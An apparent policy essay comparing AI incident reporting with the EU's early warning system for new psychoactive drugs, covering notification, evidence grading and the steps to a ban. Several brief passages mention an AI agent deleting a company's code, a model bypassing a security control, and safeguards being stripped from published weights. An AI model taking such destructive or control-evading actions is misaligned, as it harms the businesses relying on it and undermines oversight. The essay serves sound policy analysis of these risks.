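# AI incident reporting as an early warning system for dangerous capabilities: a comparison with drug early warning

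## What early warning means for drugs and for AI

An early warning system collects reports from the field so that an authority can learn of dangers it did not foresee. Regulators need one because nobody can list every hazard in advance. A chemist may change one part of a banned molecule and sell the result as something new. A company may release an AI model and its customers may find uses that no tester tried. The evidence then arrives after the product has left its maker, when a laboratory identifies an unfamiliar powder, a hospital treats a poisoning, or a business finds that an AI system has deleted its records. What can a regulator learn from these reports, and is that enough to justify a restriction?

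Europe has had an organised early warning system for drugs since 1997. The equivalents for AI are recent and scattered: legal duties on companies to report, monitors that compile news stories, companies' own disclosures, and records of how customers use a model. The drug system is a useful standard of comparison because it covers every stage from first sighting to ban, with a named body responsible for each.

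### How the EU handles a new drug

The EU Early Warning System, the network through which member states report new substances, grew out of the unexpected spread of ecstasy (MDMA) and similar synthetic drugs through Europe's dance scene in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Governments worried about the health risks, and about problems for police and courts if one country banned a substance and its neighbour did not. The EMCDDA, the EU drugs agency of the time, describes this history in its operating guidelines for the system. The 1997 agreement set out three steps (early warning, risk assessment and control), and lawmakers have kept them through every later revision.

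The network looks for new psychoactive substances, which are drugs that the UN drug conventions of 1961 and 1971 do not cover but that may pose risks similar to those of the drugs they do cover. A substance can therefore enter the system before anyone has shown that it harms people. The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA), which replaced the EMCDDA in 2024, counted 50 first reports in 2025, about one a week. That brought the number of substances it monitors to 1,050 (EUDA, 2026).

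The EU's drugs agency and the member states share responsibility for early warning. Each country has a national focal point, which gathers drug information, and a unit that works with Europol, the EU's police agency. Both must pass on what they learn about new substances without undue delay. When a substance first appears in Europe, the drugs agency formally notifies the network and starts watching for signs of harm. If the agency, the European Commission or a majority of member states think the substance might pose risks across the Union, the agency must write an initial report. It has five weeks to deliver the report once it has asked other EU agencies for information. The report must give a preliminary idea of the "nature, number and scale of incidents" that the substance might have contributed to. The European Union's *Regulation 2023/1322* (2023) has governed this procedure since July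 2024.

The Commission then has two weeks to decide whether to request a risk assessment, which it may do only if the initial report contains indications of severe public health risks. The agency's Scientific Committee carries out the assessment, normally within six weeks. In its risk assessment guidelines, the EMCDDA asked the committee to determine whether use of the substance is significant or could become so, whether the harm to health is life-threatening, and whether the harm to society is severe. Because data are usually scarce so soon after a drug appears, the committee relies mainly on expert judgement and must state the uncertainties.

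The Commission and the national governments are responsible for controlling new drugs, and the scientists who weigh the evidence have no vote on a ban. The Commission may add a substance to the EU's definition of a drug by adopting a delegated act. This is a legal measure it can take under powers that EU lawmakers have granted it in advance. Member states then have up to six months to update their own laws to match.

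Warnings also have uses other than bans, so counting bans alone leaves out much of what an early warning system does. A formal notification lets laboratories add the substance to their screening tests, and news of a potent opioid can prompt health services to stock naloxone, the antidote. In 2025 EUDA launched a separate European Drug Alert System for serious drug-related risks, which it says complements the older network.

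### What AI regulators can know before release

Illicit drug makers do not submit their products for testing, so the agency often first learns of a drug from a seizure or a casualty. AI regulators can start with more information, because developers of the most capable models test them before release. They give a model tasks, such as finding security flaws in software or answering questions about dangerous pathogens, and measure how well it does. These tests and reports of what happened in use are the two sources of knowledge about what a model can do.

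Tests before release can miss dangerous capabilities. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the science of evaluating advanced AI systems is still young, and unexpected capabilities often come to light only after a system is in use. Part of the reason, as Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) describes, is that capability is coming to depend less on how a model is trained and more on how it is used. An operator can let the model compute for longer on each problem, or have it produce many answers and keep the best. A programmer can embed it in software that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act in repeated steps, which can turn a modest model into a powerful agent. Engineers can also compress a model until it runs on consumer hardware, where the provider cannot monitor it. A test before release covers only the setups the testers thought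 to try. Models that go on learning after release would make testing before release even less complete, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* points out, because the system in use might drift away from the one the developer tested.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists continued monitoring after release as one of its measures, because a large and varied population of users can bring out capabilities nobody had identified. The EMCDDA makes nearly the same point about drugs, that some risks can't be known until larger numbers of people have taken the substance. This is probably the best argument for field reporting in either domain, but it is an uncomfortable one, because the people who supply the information are often the people who run the risk.

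*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), an early plan for government early warning on AI, proposed that governments watch research progress and large concentrations of computing power to learn who was likely to build highly capable systems. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) focused instead on models already in use, with developers tracking incidents through user reports, news and public databases.

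Capability monitoring means tracking what AI systems can do, through tests before release and evidence from use. For example, a provider (the company that develops a model and supplies it under its own name) might measure a model's skill at finding security flaws, then later check whether customers are getting further than it expected from the tests. A capability restriction is any decision that limits what a model can do or who can use it. Restrictions range from small ones, such as switching off a model's ability to run code, to withdrawing the model altogether.

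### Incidents, hazards, near misses and signals

People who write about AI failures use these four words loosely, and they disagree outright about one of them. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) contains the definitions that the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, now uses. It defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. In one example from *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), criminals used AI to help carry out a $25.6 million financial scam. The EU's AI Act has a narrower legal category, the serious incident, which it defines by a list of grave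 harms.

A hazard is something that could cause harm. An AI agent with permission to delete a company's files is a hazard even if it never deletes one. The EMCDDA warns its assessors against confusing hazard with risk, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The same agent poses a small risk if the company keeps good backups and a large one if it keeps none.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an agent issues a command to delete files, and an access check blocks it. Perset and Aranda's OECD definitions class near misses as hazards because no harm occurred. Wei and Heim count them as incidents because an event occurred, and reserve "hazard" for system conditions that might later lead to one. A database that follows Wei and Heim will therefore show more incidents than one that follows the OECD, even if the same events occurred. It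 is clearest to use "incident" for events that cause harm, "near miss" for events that could have but did not, and "hazard" for standing conditions that could lead to either.

Near misses are especially valuable for early warning because a regulator can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. The drug network's approximate counterpart is what the EMCDDA calls "accidents waiting to happen", situations that point to a more serious event to come. National focal points are supposed to speed up their reports of these and other events with a potentially high impact on public health.

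The last of the four terms, signal, refers to information rather than an event. A signal suggests a new or changed risk that deserves assessment but does not yet prove it. Orphines, a family of synthetic opioids, are a current example. EUDA records 18 deaths linked to them between June 2024 and January 2026, and two orphines, cychlorphine and spirochlorphine, are under EU investigation. These links do not establish how far the drug caused each death, which is one reason to investigate. In AI, a signal might be three unconnected customers reporting that the same model had bypassed the same security control. A single incident can be a signal if it adds to what the regulator already knows, which many incidents of a familiar kind may not do.

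### Existence, harm and new capability

A report from the field may establish that a product exists, that it caused harm, or that it can do something previously unknown. Each finding needs different proof, and any one can occur without the others.

Drug early warning is strongest at establishing that a substance exists. One good chemical analysis of a seized powder is enough to determine a substance's structure and show that it has reached the European market. For AI, this kind of finding is usually less useful, because companies announce their models and a regulator hardly needs an incident to learn that a well-known chatbot exists. It is somewhat more useful when someone has modified a freely downloadable model, or built an agent around it, without telling anyone.

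Harm is harder to establish in both fields. To connect a drug with an injury, the EMCDDA ranks toxicology from body fluids or tissues as the strongest evidence, because it shows that the patient took the substance. Analysis of tablets or powder found at the scene gives further support. The patient's own account is much weaker evidence, because people often do not know what they have taken. Even a positive blood test may leave the cause uncertain if the patient had taken several drugs. For AI, the closest equivalent to a blood test is a log of what users asked and what the system did, which the company running the system generally holds. Causation can also be less direct than in a poisoning, since AI's part in a harm is often indirect, diffuse and hard to predict, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). In the $25.6 million scam, the loss is clear, but the criminals and the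 victim's payment checks also contributed to the outcome, and a report of the loss alone does not distinguish their roles from the AI's.

A new capability can be discovered without anyone being harmed. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) describes a case from 2021 involving MegaSyn, a program that designs molecules for drug discovery and normally penalises those it expects to be toxic. Two researchers reversed that setting so that the program sought toxicity instead. Within hours, on a laptop from 2015, it listed more than 40,000 toxins, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. These predictions did not prove that anyone could make the substances or that they would work as forecast, but they did show that a tool for finding medicines could propose poisons. A reporting scheme that accepts only harmful events would have excluded this discovery.

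To recognise a capability as new, a regulator also needs a record of what people already knew, and for this, pre-release tests and reports from use depend on each other. Where that record is incomplete, drug assessors can sometimes infer a substance's effects. If a new opioid reaches and acts on the same brain receptor as known opioids, they can expect similar effects, though the EMCDDA cautions that similarity to a single known substance is rarely enough. AI assessors have no equally settled theory for predicting a model's abilities from its design.

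Capability also differs from propensity, a system's tendency to use an ability it has. Wei and Heim mention a case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Any program with the right permissions can delete files, so the incident revealed little about new abilities, though it did show something about how the system behaves with those permissions. The obvious remedy would be to narrow the permissions rather than weaken the model. A regulator who treats every alarming incident as proof of a dangerous capability will sometimes restrict the wrong thing.

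### Published comparisons with drugs and medicines

No published work appears to compare AI incident reporting with early warning for illicit drugs, so this comparison is original analysis. The closest precedents concern medicines. Ansari draws lessons for monitoring AI in use from pharmacovigilance (tracking medicines' side effects once they are on sale), aviation safety reports and the monitoring of financial transactions. Wei and Heim include pharmaceuticals among the nine American industries whose reporting systems they examine. The nearest parallel on controlled lists is in a companion to Ansari's paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). It covers the Chemical Weapons Convention and its schedules of chemicals ranked by risk, and warns that each such analogy has significant limits. That caution is sensible, because the choice of analogy has materially influenced internet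 policy and AI law in cases traced by the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, which gathers 55 analogies for AI.

Medicines and illicit drugs resemble different parts of the AI market. A medicine has a known manufacturer, which must test it before sale and can recall it. A company that runs a model on its own computers is in much the same position, and can cut off access if a serious problem emerges. A new psychoactive substance has no manufacturer willing to come forward, and a ban may shift the trade to other substances. EUDA thinks China's July 2025 ban on nitazenes, another opioid family, may redirect the market towards alternatives at a time when reports of orphines are rising. AI comes closest to this when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone can then copy the model, remove its safeguards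 by further training, and run it privately. Fast Company's *You can't recall AI like a defective drug* rejects pharmaceutical-style governance for technology in general. Its title is accurate for published weights, but a provider can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers.

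## Laboratory identifications and poisoning reports in drug early warning

EUDA learns about new drugs mainly from reports that a laboratory has identified an unfamiliar substance, or that a doctor or forensic examiner suspects a drug was involved in an illness or death. The EMCDDA wrote the detailed rules for both kinds of report in 2019 and 2020, before EUDA replaced it, so some procedures may have changed. Most of the rules are in guidance notes by Michael Evans-Brown, who worked on early warning at the EMCDDA.

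### From a seized parcel to a formal notification

Suppose customs officers at an international mail centre open a parcel labelled as plant food and find 200 grams of white powder. They send it to a forensic laboratory before anyone has taken any, and a chemist works out its structure and finds that the UN drug conventions do not cover it. According to the EMCDDA, laboratories first identify most new substances in police or customs seizures. They find the rest in other samples, such as test purchases from online shops, pills that people bring to drug-checking services, residue in used syringes, or a patient's blood.

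The laboratory passes its findings to the national focal point, which sends the agency a case report. In *Nota de orientación n.º 3*, the Spanish edition of the note on what countries should report, Evans-Brown (2019) says that besides the chemical name, the report should give the laboratory's methods and data, the place and date of the seizure, the weight and colour of the powder, how the sender hid it, any misleading label, the countries it passed through, and any other drugs in the same sample. For tablets, it should add the weight, diameter and logo. Details like the logo can help police elsewhere recognise the same product, though they don't help a chemist identify the molecule.

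The agency then decides whether the substance is a new psychoactive substance. Evans-Brown (2020), in *Nota de orientación 2*, describes how its staff compare the report with the legal definition, search patents and scientific papers, and consider what scientists know about similar drugs. If they have too little information, they ask the focal point for more, and the focal point asks the laboratory. If nothing more turns up, the agency discards the report. It also discards reports of substances outside the definition, and must then tell the focal point why.

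If the powder passes, the agency issues a formal notification on behalf of the country that found it. This is the first official report to the EU system that a laboratory has identified a named substance in Europe. It gives the substance's names and identifiers, its chemical and physical properties, the methods used to identify it, the circumstances of the find, and whatever scientists know about its effects on the body, which may be very little at this point. The focal points forward the notification to their own laboratories and health services, and monitoring begins. Each focal point should then report quickly when the substance first appears in its country. Later finds can wait for the annual report, which each country submits in January for the year before.

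The EMCDDA used formal notifications alongside alerts, which required the network's immediate attention, and two less urgent kinds of communication, advisories and briefings. A formal notification is therefore distinct from an emergency message, and it is not a public warning either, because recipients may not publish it without the agency's permission.

### How other laboratories find the same molecule

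Chemists normally confirm an identification by testing the unknown sample against a reference standard, a pure sample of a known substance. Laboratories usually can't buy a standard for a newly discovered drug, so the agency insists on receiving the first laboratory's data to use in place of one. A chemist in another country can then check whether measurements of a local sample match the published ones. EMCDDA's *The EU Early Warning System on new psychoactive substances (NPS)* describes the data as a substitute for standards only "to a certain extent", so a laboratory that later obtains a real standard can be more confident in its identification.

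The notification also changes what laboratories look for. Much routine drug screening checks a sample against a list of known compounds and can miss a compound that is not on the list. Once toxicologists add the new substance to their screening, they can find it in blood and urine as well as in powders. Laboratories in Lisbon and Helsinki can then identify the same molecule even if it was sold as heroin in one city and as a legal stimulant in the other.

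AI systems have no identifier as stable as a molecular structure. A company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and the same model may behave differently when given new tools. Two reports that mention the same chatbot may therefore concern different systems, and an investigator would need version numbers and settings to know whether they do.

The agency dates a first identification from the day the substance was seized or sampled, not the day it was analysed or reported. If a second country seized the same substance earlier but was slow to test it, its report can arrive months later and still carry the earlier date, so the official first identification is only the earliest one reported so far.

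### How many new substances Europe finds

The yearly number of first reports has changed little in recent years, and there were 50 in 2025. The agency was monitoring more than 860 substances in December 2021, and the total grew by roughly 190 over the next four years, to 1,050.

Under the original 1997 rules, which lasted until 2005, the system recorded just over 30 new drugs. It recorded 676 between 2005 and late 2018, about half of them synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, or synthetic cathinones, which are stimulants. The pace peaked at around 100 a year in 2014 and 2015, when shops and websites sold "legal highs" openly. The EMCDDA thought the later fall to around 50 a year was partly due to European efforts to stop open sales, and perhaps also to controls and police work in source countries such as China.

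These counts measure how many new substances have been detected, and they are a poor guide to how much people use them. A compound found in a single envelope adds one to the total, as does a drug sold in twenty countries. Few of the drugs that the system recorded before 2005 were widespread, and most soon disappeared from the market. The figure of 1,050 is a running total of the substances the agency has to monitor, many of which may no longer be in circulation.

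The weight of a seizure can also be misleading, because a small amount of a new synthetic opioid may matter more than a large amount of a weak stimulant. Lorraine Nolan, EUDA's executive director, told Euronews (2026) that one gram of such an opioid is enough for several thousand lethal doses.

The wider statistics also lag. EUDA's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026) covers 29 countries and describes the situation up to the end of 2025, but many of its national data sets stop at December 2024 because countries need time to compile them. Such annual data are useful for spotting trends but too slow to warn anyone about a drug that arrived last month. The case reports and notifications are meant to provide that warning.

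### Which poisonings countries must report

Suppose that, four months after the parcel, an emergency department in another country treats a man who has almost stopped breathing. His friends say he snorted a white powder. The network calls this a serious adverse event, which *Nota de orientación 1* (Evans-Brown, 2020) defines as harm to a person, associated with a drug, that causes death, threatens life, needs intensive emergency treatment or a hospital stay, or leaves a lasting disability. Dependence and birth defects also count, as do other medically important events that could have become worse, such as a seizure that did not lead to a hospital stay.

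The man's case qualifies even if no laboratory has tested anything. If doctors took a sample, the focal point's report should state what type it was, such as blood or urine, whether he was alive when they took it, and what the toxicologist found. The report should also describe the case without including personal data.

Focal points must report without undue delay, which leaves much to their judgement. The EMCDDA's 2019 guidelines add a firm two-week deadline for when the agency asks for more information while preparing an initial report on a substance. The most worrying events go through a fast track. Evans-Brown (2020), in *Nota orientativa 4*, tells focal points to prioritise severe poisonings and deaths under forensic investigation, especially where the investigators think the drug caused or contributed to the harm. The fast track also covers events that are unusual for the time and place,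 threats that could cross a border, unusually strong products, and drugs sold as something else, such as fake medicines that contain fentanils (a family of very potent opioids) and tablets of the stimulant PMMA sold as ecstasy. Focal points should also promptly report new groups of users and new products such as nasal sprays, though with lower priority.

Outbreaks, which are rises in serious cases above the level normally expected in a given place or group, have their own procedure. Evans-Brown (2020) suggests in *Nota orientativa 5* that focal points should usually consider an outbreak when they see three or more cases. They should report a suspected outbreak even if nobody knows which substance is responsible. On the form, they record how severe each poisoning was, from 0 (none) to 4 (fatal), whether the product is still on sale, whether the danger could spread abroad, and whether an antidote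 worked and local hospitals have enough of it. A health service can act on most of this information before a laboratory has identified the substance.

### Grading the evidence for exposure

When a poisoning report arrives, the network grades the evidence that the patient took the drug in question, using a scale that Evans-Brown sets out in his note on terminology. The grade depends heavily on "linked samples", such as powder from the patient's pocket, which investigators collect while looking into the poisoning.

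| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unable to assess | Too little information to judge | A hospital reports a collapse and gives no details |
| No exposure | Available information indicates that the patient did not take the drug | The patient never opened the suspect packet |
| Suspected | Only a name that someone gave, or packaging | A friend says what the powder was |
| Possible | Analysis found the drug in a linked sample, but nothing suggests that the patient took that sample | Police find the powder elsewhere at the party |
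| Probable | Analysis found the drug in a linked sample, and the patient quite likely took it | The patient was seen snorting from the bag that the laboratory tested |
| Confirmed | Analysis found the drug in a biological sample from the patient | The drug is in the patient's blood or urine |

Linked samples remain useful even when a blood test confirms that the drug entered the body, because they can indicate its form and how it was taken. For example, a swab from the man's nostrils might show traces of the powder, which would suggest that he snorted it.

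In a large outbreak, confirmed cases can be a tiny minority. *Nota orientativa 7* (Evans-Brown, 2020) cites a mass poisoning in Ituri, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in 2014 and 2015. Tablets sold as diazepam, a common sedative, instead contained haloperidol, an antipsychotic, and 930 people developed dystonia, in which muscles contract involuntarily. Laboratories confirmed haloperidol in nine urine samples, so only about 1% of the cases would have reached the top grade for a urine result, and a regulator who counted only confirmed cases would have missed the rest. Laboratories also tested tablets in circulation and found 10 to 20 milligrams of haloperidol in each. The similar symptoms, the urine samples and the contents of the tablets are together persuasive evidence that haloperidol caused the outbreak, even though the evidence for most individual patients was weaker.

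### Why mixed drug use makes causation hard

The top grade establishes that the patient took the drug, but not that the drug caused the harm. Suppose the man's blood contains the new substance, an opioid, along with a sedative and alcohol. All three can slow breathing, so his doctors cannot determine from the blood test alone whether he would have collapsed without the opioid.

At least 7,600 people died of overdoses in the EU in 2024, and most of the deaths involved more than one substance, according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces rising drug overdose deaths and trafficking woes, new report warns*. Opioids were the leading cause, usually in combination with other drugs.

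The amount of a drug in the blood is a limited guide to the harm it causes. People who take an opioid regularly develop tolerance and need more for the same effect, so one person's usual dose could kill another. The EMCDDA lists other circumstances that affect the danger. A user who swallows a slow-acting drug may think the first dose was too weak and take a second. Someone who takes a drug alone has nobody there to call for help. Continuous dancing in a hot room makes overheating more likely with some drugs. The drug contributes to the harm in each of these cases, but might have caused none in other circumstances.

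The EMCDDA has forensic experts review the case reports and judge how far the new substance contributed. They have no formula for this and must consider the other drugs, the patient's history and what scientists know about related substances. One death in which toxicologists found only the new drug may be more informative than several in which it was one of five drugs, although an undetected drug or an illness could still have contributed to that death.

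With the same caution, Evans-Brown distinguishes a potential risk, where there is some reason to suspect a link with the drug, from an identified risk, where the evidence of a link is adequate. An assessor can record a potential risk without any casualties, for instance by inferring it from known opioids.

Separating exposure from causation would be sensible in AI incident reports too. A log might confirm that a model wrote an attacker's code but not show whether the attack would have succeeded without the model. If an incident database recorded both judgements in one field, such as "caused by AI", readers could not tell them apart.

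### Substances of high concern

Some of the worst poisonings in the drug market come from substances that nobody takes on purpose. The Congolese outbreak involved haloperidol, which is a medicine and not a new psychoactive substance, so a warning system that screened only for new drugs could have missed it.

For this reason the EMCDDA kept a list of substances of high concern. These substances are toxic and can cause mass poisonings if they get into the drug supply, but they are neither new psychoactive substances nor controlled drugs. The 2020 list has twelve entries, including lead, strychnine, three rat poisons, the asthma drug clenbuterol, and vitamin E acetate when it is meant to be inhaled. One diabetes medicine is listed twice, as glibenclamide and glyburide. The agency later added an industrial chemical, 4,4'-methylenedianiline, according to the EMCDDA's *Guidance Note 7*.

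A focal point should send a fast report when a laboratory finds one of these substances in a drug, or in something sold as a drug. A reasonable probability of some connection with the drug market is enough. The focal point should also report a substance found in a blood or urine sample from a poisoned patient, unless it was part of the patient's treatment. Doctors give atropine as a medicine, for example, so its presence in a hospital patient may simply be due to treatment. Evans-Brown tells focal points to report if they are in doubt.

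The outbreaks behind the list show why a laboratory should keep testing after it finds the first drug. In Illinois in 2018, people who had used synthetic cannabinoids began to bleed severely because the products contained a long-acting rat poison that prevents blood from clotting. A chemist who correctly identified the cannabinoid and stopped there would have missed the cause of the bleeding. Similarly, opium contaminated with lead poisoned users in Iran in 2016 and 2017.

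The same mistake is possible in AI, where people could blame a prominent model for a fault in the software around it. A reporting form that records only which model was involved would make this mistake more likely.

### Watching the news and social media

National reports can be slow, and some dangers begin outside Europe, so the EMCDDA built a system to monitor open sources in several languages. In 2019 the system used Google Alerts, Twitter and MedISys, a medical news monitor developed by the European Commission's research centre. These covered thousands of sources, including news outlets, health agencies and police forces. The agency most wanted to detect mass poisonings, which can appear in local news before it receives any official report.

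The agency treats what it finds there as unconfirmed. Even a statement by a government department counts as unofficial if it arrives through this channel. If a newspaper reports that six people have collapsed at a festival in a member state, the agency asks the national focal point to confirm or refute the report. A refuted story may still need a message to the network, because a false rumour about a deadly batch can also cause trouble.

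Confirmation establishes only that the event happened. The agency's staff then analyse and assess the signal and decide how urgent it is. They may do nothing more, or they may send a warning to the network, monitor the substance more closely, or consider whether to write the initial report that can lead to a ban.

### How each kind of report prompts a search for the other

A laboratory can identify a drug with certainty while the agency still doesn't know whether it is dangerous. The powder in the parcel had harmed nobody when the chemist identified it. In a poisoning report, the injury is clear but the cause may be unknown. Evans-Brown counts a first identification as a signal whether or not anyone has been harmed, so the agency can start monitoring a drug before it injures someone.

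After the notification, toxicologists can test patients for the new substance, and the agency watches for reports of harm. If the man with breathing trouble arrives at the hospital four months later, his doctors have some chance of learning what he took. Without the earlier drug seizure, his blood might have tested negative for every opioid on the laboratory's list.

The search can also start from the hospital. Investigators may ask for blood and urine samples, test any remaining powder, and try to trace its source. If they find a compound not previously reported in Europe, the patient's sample provides the first identification and leads to a formal notification. In the Congolese outbreak, the muscle spasms appeared first, and their cause was found by analysing the tablets.

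Intensive monitoring is the agency's main way of examining a substance more closely. *Nota orientativa 6* (Evans-Brown, 2020) explains that the agency may add a substance to the intensive monitoring list because of reports of harm, seizures, its pharmacology, or because it seems likely to spread. The agency tells the network why it has added the substance. It can then ask countries for unpublished data and search the scientific literature regularly, and every new event involving the substance goes on the fast track. The agency removes the substance if it no longer appears to pose a serious risk or if the EU or the UN brings it under legal control, and can add it again if new evidence arrives.

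Looking harder for a drug after its notification can increase the number of reports even if its use has not grown. Suppose that hospitals report two poisonings with a substance before its notification and twelve in the months after it. The drug may have spread. But laboratories may also have started to recognise it in cases that they would previously have left unexplained, while the fast track brought in reports that would otherwise have waited for January. To separate these explanations, an analyst would want to know how many patients the laboratories tested in each period, or to have stored samples from before the notification retested. The counts also omit some deaths that never enter the system.

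### The European Drug Alert System and Euro-DEN Plus

EUDA has added services since its mandate expanded in July 2024. One of them, the European Drug Alert System, lets countries exchange information quickly and lets the agency issue warnings that may include response options, according to a EUDA notice on drogy-info.cz, a Czech drug information site. The system covers serious drug-related risks in general, including those from substances that are not new.

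According to Euronews (2026), EUDA has also added a unit that tries to anticipate how new substances might behave and a network of forensic and toxicology laboratories. Both are relevant to the delay between finding a drug and understanding it. More laboratory capacity should help with the most common weakness in poisoning reports, the lack of chemical analysis, but only if someone takes a sample from the patient.

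Euro-DEN Plus, the European Drug Emergencies Network, collects data on drug emergencies from hospitals. EUDA publishes the network's data alongside results from other specialist networks that test waste water, the residue in used syringes, and samples that people bring to drug-checking services. Emergency departments see patients who have taken cocaine or heroin as well as those who have taken something new, so their records can show how many cases to expect in an ordinary month. Individual case reports do not provide this baseline, which is needed to recognise an outbreak because an outbreak is by definition more cases than expected.

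The hospital data also have limits. EUDA generally presents the specialist networks' findings by city, and a rise in one city's emergencies does not necessarily mean a similar rise nationwide. People who recover at home or die before help arrives do not appear in emergency department records. A rise can justify asking the city's toxicologists to test more patients, but only the test results can show whether a new drug is responsible.

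## How often drug notifications lead to control

Few of the new drugs that laboratories find in Europe come under EU-wide control. The EU's drugs agency was monitoring 1,050 new psychoactive substances at the end of 2025. The list of those that the EU itself has brought under its drug-trafficking law has 24 numbered entries. An entry can cover more than one substance, so the share controlled this way is probably between 2% and 4%.

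### The legal steps and how long they take

The agency has no deadline for deciding whether to write an initial report on a substance. The EMCDDA's risk assessment report on 3-MMC, a stimulant, lists the five criteria the agency applied in 2021: reports of health problems, reports of social problems, seizures of the drug, its pharmacology and similarity to better-studied drugs, and its potential to spread.

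Under the European Union regulation now in force, the agency usually has five weeks from when it starts to complete its report, or six if the report covers several substances with similar structures. It asks the European Medicines Agency whether any medicine contains the substance, Europol whether criminal groups are involved, and the EU's chemicals, disease control and food safety bodies for any data they hold. The report covers the incidents and the substance's chemistry, manufacture, legitimate uses, national restrictions and any assessment by the UN. The agency works from the information it has and does not need to commission new studies.

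If the Commission requests a risk assessment, it can give the Scientific Committee more than the usual six weeks for further research. The law rules out an assessment if the substance is an active ingredient in an authorised medicine or in one under trial. It also rules one out if the UN system is close to a decision or has already decided against control, unless there is enough information to suggest that the EU needs its own assessment.

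After the assessment, the European Commission must adopt a delegated directive without undue delay, unless it concludes within six weeks that control is unnecessary and explains why. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have two months to object and can extend that period by two more months.

The European Commission has used the procedure twice since the start of 2022. *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2022/1326* (2022) controlled 3-MMC and 3-CMC, and *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/2062* (2025) controlled 2-MMC, NEP and 4-BMC. All five are synthetic cathinones, stimulants related to the active substance in the khat plant.

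| Step | Limit in current law | 3-MMC | 2-MMC, NEP and 4-BMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency submits initial report | 5 weeks after it asks other agencies | 18 October 2021 | 4 April 2025 |
| Commission requests assessment | 2 weeks | 27 October 2021 | 15 April 2025 |
| Agency submits risk assessment | 6 weeks | 25 November 2021 | 27 May 2025 |
| Commission adopts directive | "Without undue delay" | 18 March 2022 | 14 October 2025 |
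| Publication, after Parliament and Council review | 2 months for review, extendable by 2 | 29 July 2022 | 23 December 2025 |
| Deadline for national laws | 6 months after entry into force | 18 February 2023 | 12 July 2026 |

In 2025 the agency took 53 days to go from initial reports to finished risk assessments. The remaining steps, up to the deadline for national laws, took more than thirteen months. Parliament asked for the extra two months to examine the 3-MMC directive but did not object to it, according to Parltrack's record of the file, *Inclusion of new psychoactive substances in the definition of 'drug'* (2022).

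The procedure was slower until November 2018. The Council decided on each substance, the scientists had twelve weeks to assess its risks, and member states had a year to change their laws. The 2018 reform gave the decision to the Commission and cut the scientists' time to six weeks and the national deadline to six months. The European Union also urged governments to act sooner where they could.

### How many substances reach each stage

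The agency assessed its first drug, MBDB, in 1998, according to EUDA's *Interactive timeline. 25 years of the EU Early Warning System*. The EMCDDA's risk assessment report on 3-CMC is number 35 in the agency's published series, and three assessments in 2025 bring the total to 38, just under 4% of the substances notified. If an initial report preceded every assessment, as the law now requires, the agency has written at least 40 initial reports, counting the two it published in 2026 on the opioids cychlorphine and spirochlorphine.

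About 96% of substances drop out before the initial report. Those that get one have a good chance of being controlled. When the European Commission added 3-MMC and 3-CMC to the list of controlled drugs, it called this a technical act that left it limited discretion, because the decision rested on the scientists' assessments. For the same reason, it did not publish the draft for public comment.

The powers that the Commission gained in 2018 have produced few new controls. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022) lists four uses up to June 2022, and the 2025 directive is the fifth. The first use only moved onto the list five substances that the Council had already controlled under the old rules. The other four added eight new substances: the opioid isotonitazene in 2020, two synthetic cannabinoids in 2021, and the five cathinones.

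All five cathinones had been on the European market for at least seven years when the Commission controlled them. The overall ratio therefore can't predict whether a newly identified drug will be controlled. It compares all substances notified since 1997 with those controlled so far, and some that are still uncontrolled may be controlled in ten years' time.

### Why most notifications go no further

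Many new drugs soon disappear from the market, so the EU has little to gain from banning them. Some later return, though. Seizures of 4-BMC declined between 2017 and 2023, but in 2024 authorities seized about a tonne, 97% of all the 4-BMC seized since monitoring began.

National governments also act without waiting for the EU. By the time the scientists assessed 3-MMC, 22 of the 27 member states had restricted it, fifteen through drug laws, six through separate laws on new psychoactive substances, and Lithuania through its medicines law. Only Bulgaria, Greece, Luxembourg, Romania and Spain had no restrictions. For most countries, EU control therefore mainly aligned their criminal law with their neighbours'. A substance that causes problems in only two or three countries can be controlled in all of them without ever meeting the test of a risk at Union level.

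New substances can also become controlled through the UN, because EU law treats anything covered by the UN drug conventions as a drug. A UN decision can therefore make an EU assessment unnecessary. 4-CMC, a close relative of 3-CMC, is one of several cathinones under UN control. A count of the EU's own list omits substances controlled this way, so it understates how many new drugs become illegal.

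### 3-MMC, from one parcel to an EU ban

On 27 June 2012, customs officers in Gothenburg, Sweden, seized 51.1 grams of powder. A laboratory identified it as 3-MMC, and on 5 September the EMCDDA notified the network on Sweden's behalf. 3-MMC is almost the same as mephedrone, a former "legal high" that governments had begun to ban. The two molecules differ only in where a methyl group, a small group of atoms, sits on a ring of carbon atoms. The EMCDDA thought sellers were offering 3-MMC at least partly as a legal replacement for mephedrone.

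For years the case for an EU ban on 3-MMC looked weak. China controlled the drug in October 2015. The World Health Organization's expert committee reviewed it in November 2016, but could not reach a consensus and postponed its opinion. European seizures fell between 2016 and 2018, so an official in 2018 might reasonably have concluded that the problem was going away without a ban.

In 2020, authorities in Europe seized about 740 kilograms of 3-MMC powder, more than a quarter of everything they had seized since 2012. Around 600 kilograms of it came from India, a new source. The agency put the drug under intensive monitoring on 2 March 2021 and decided on 9 September to write an initial report. The Netherlands banned 3-MMC on 28 October, the day after the Commission requested the risk assessment. The deadline for national laws came more than ten and a half years after the Gothenburg seizure,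 and the formal procedure took up only the last sixteen months of that time.

### What the scientists knew about 3-MMC

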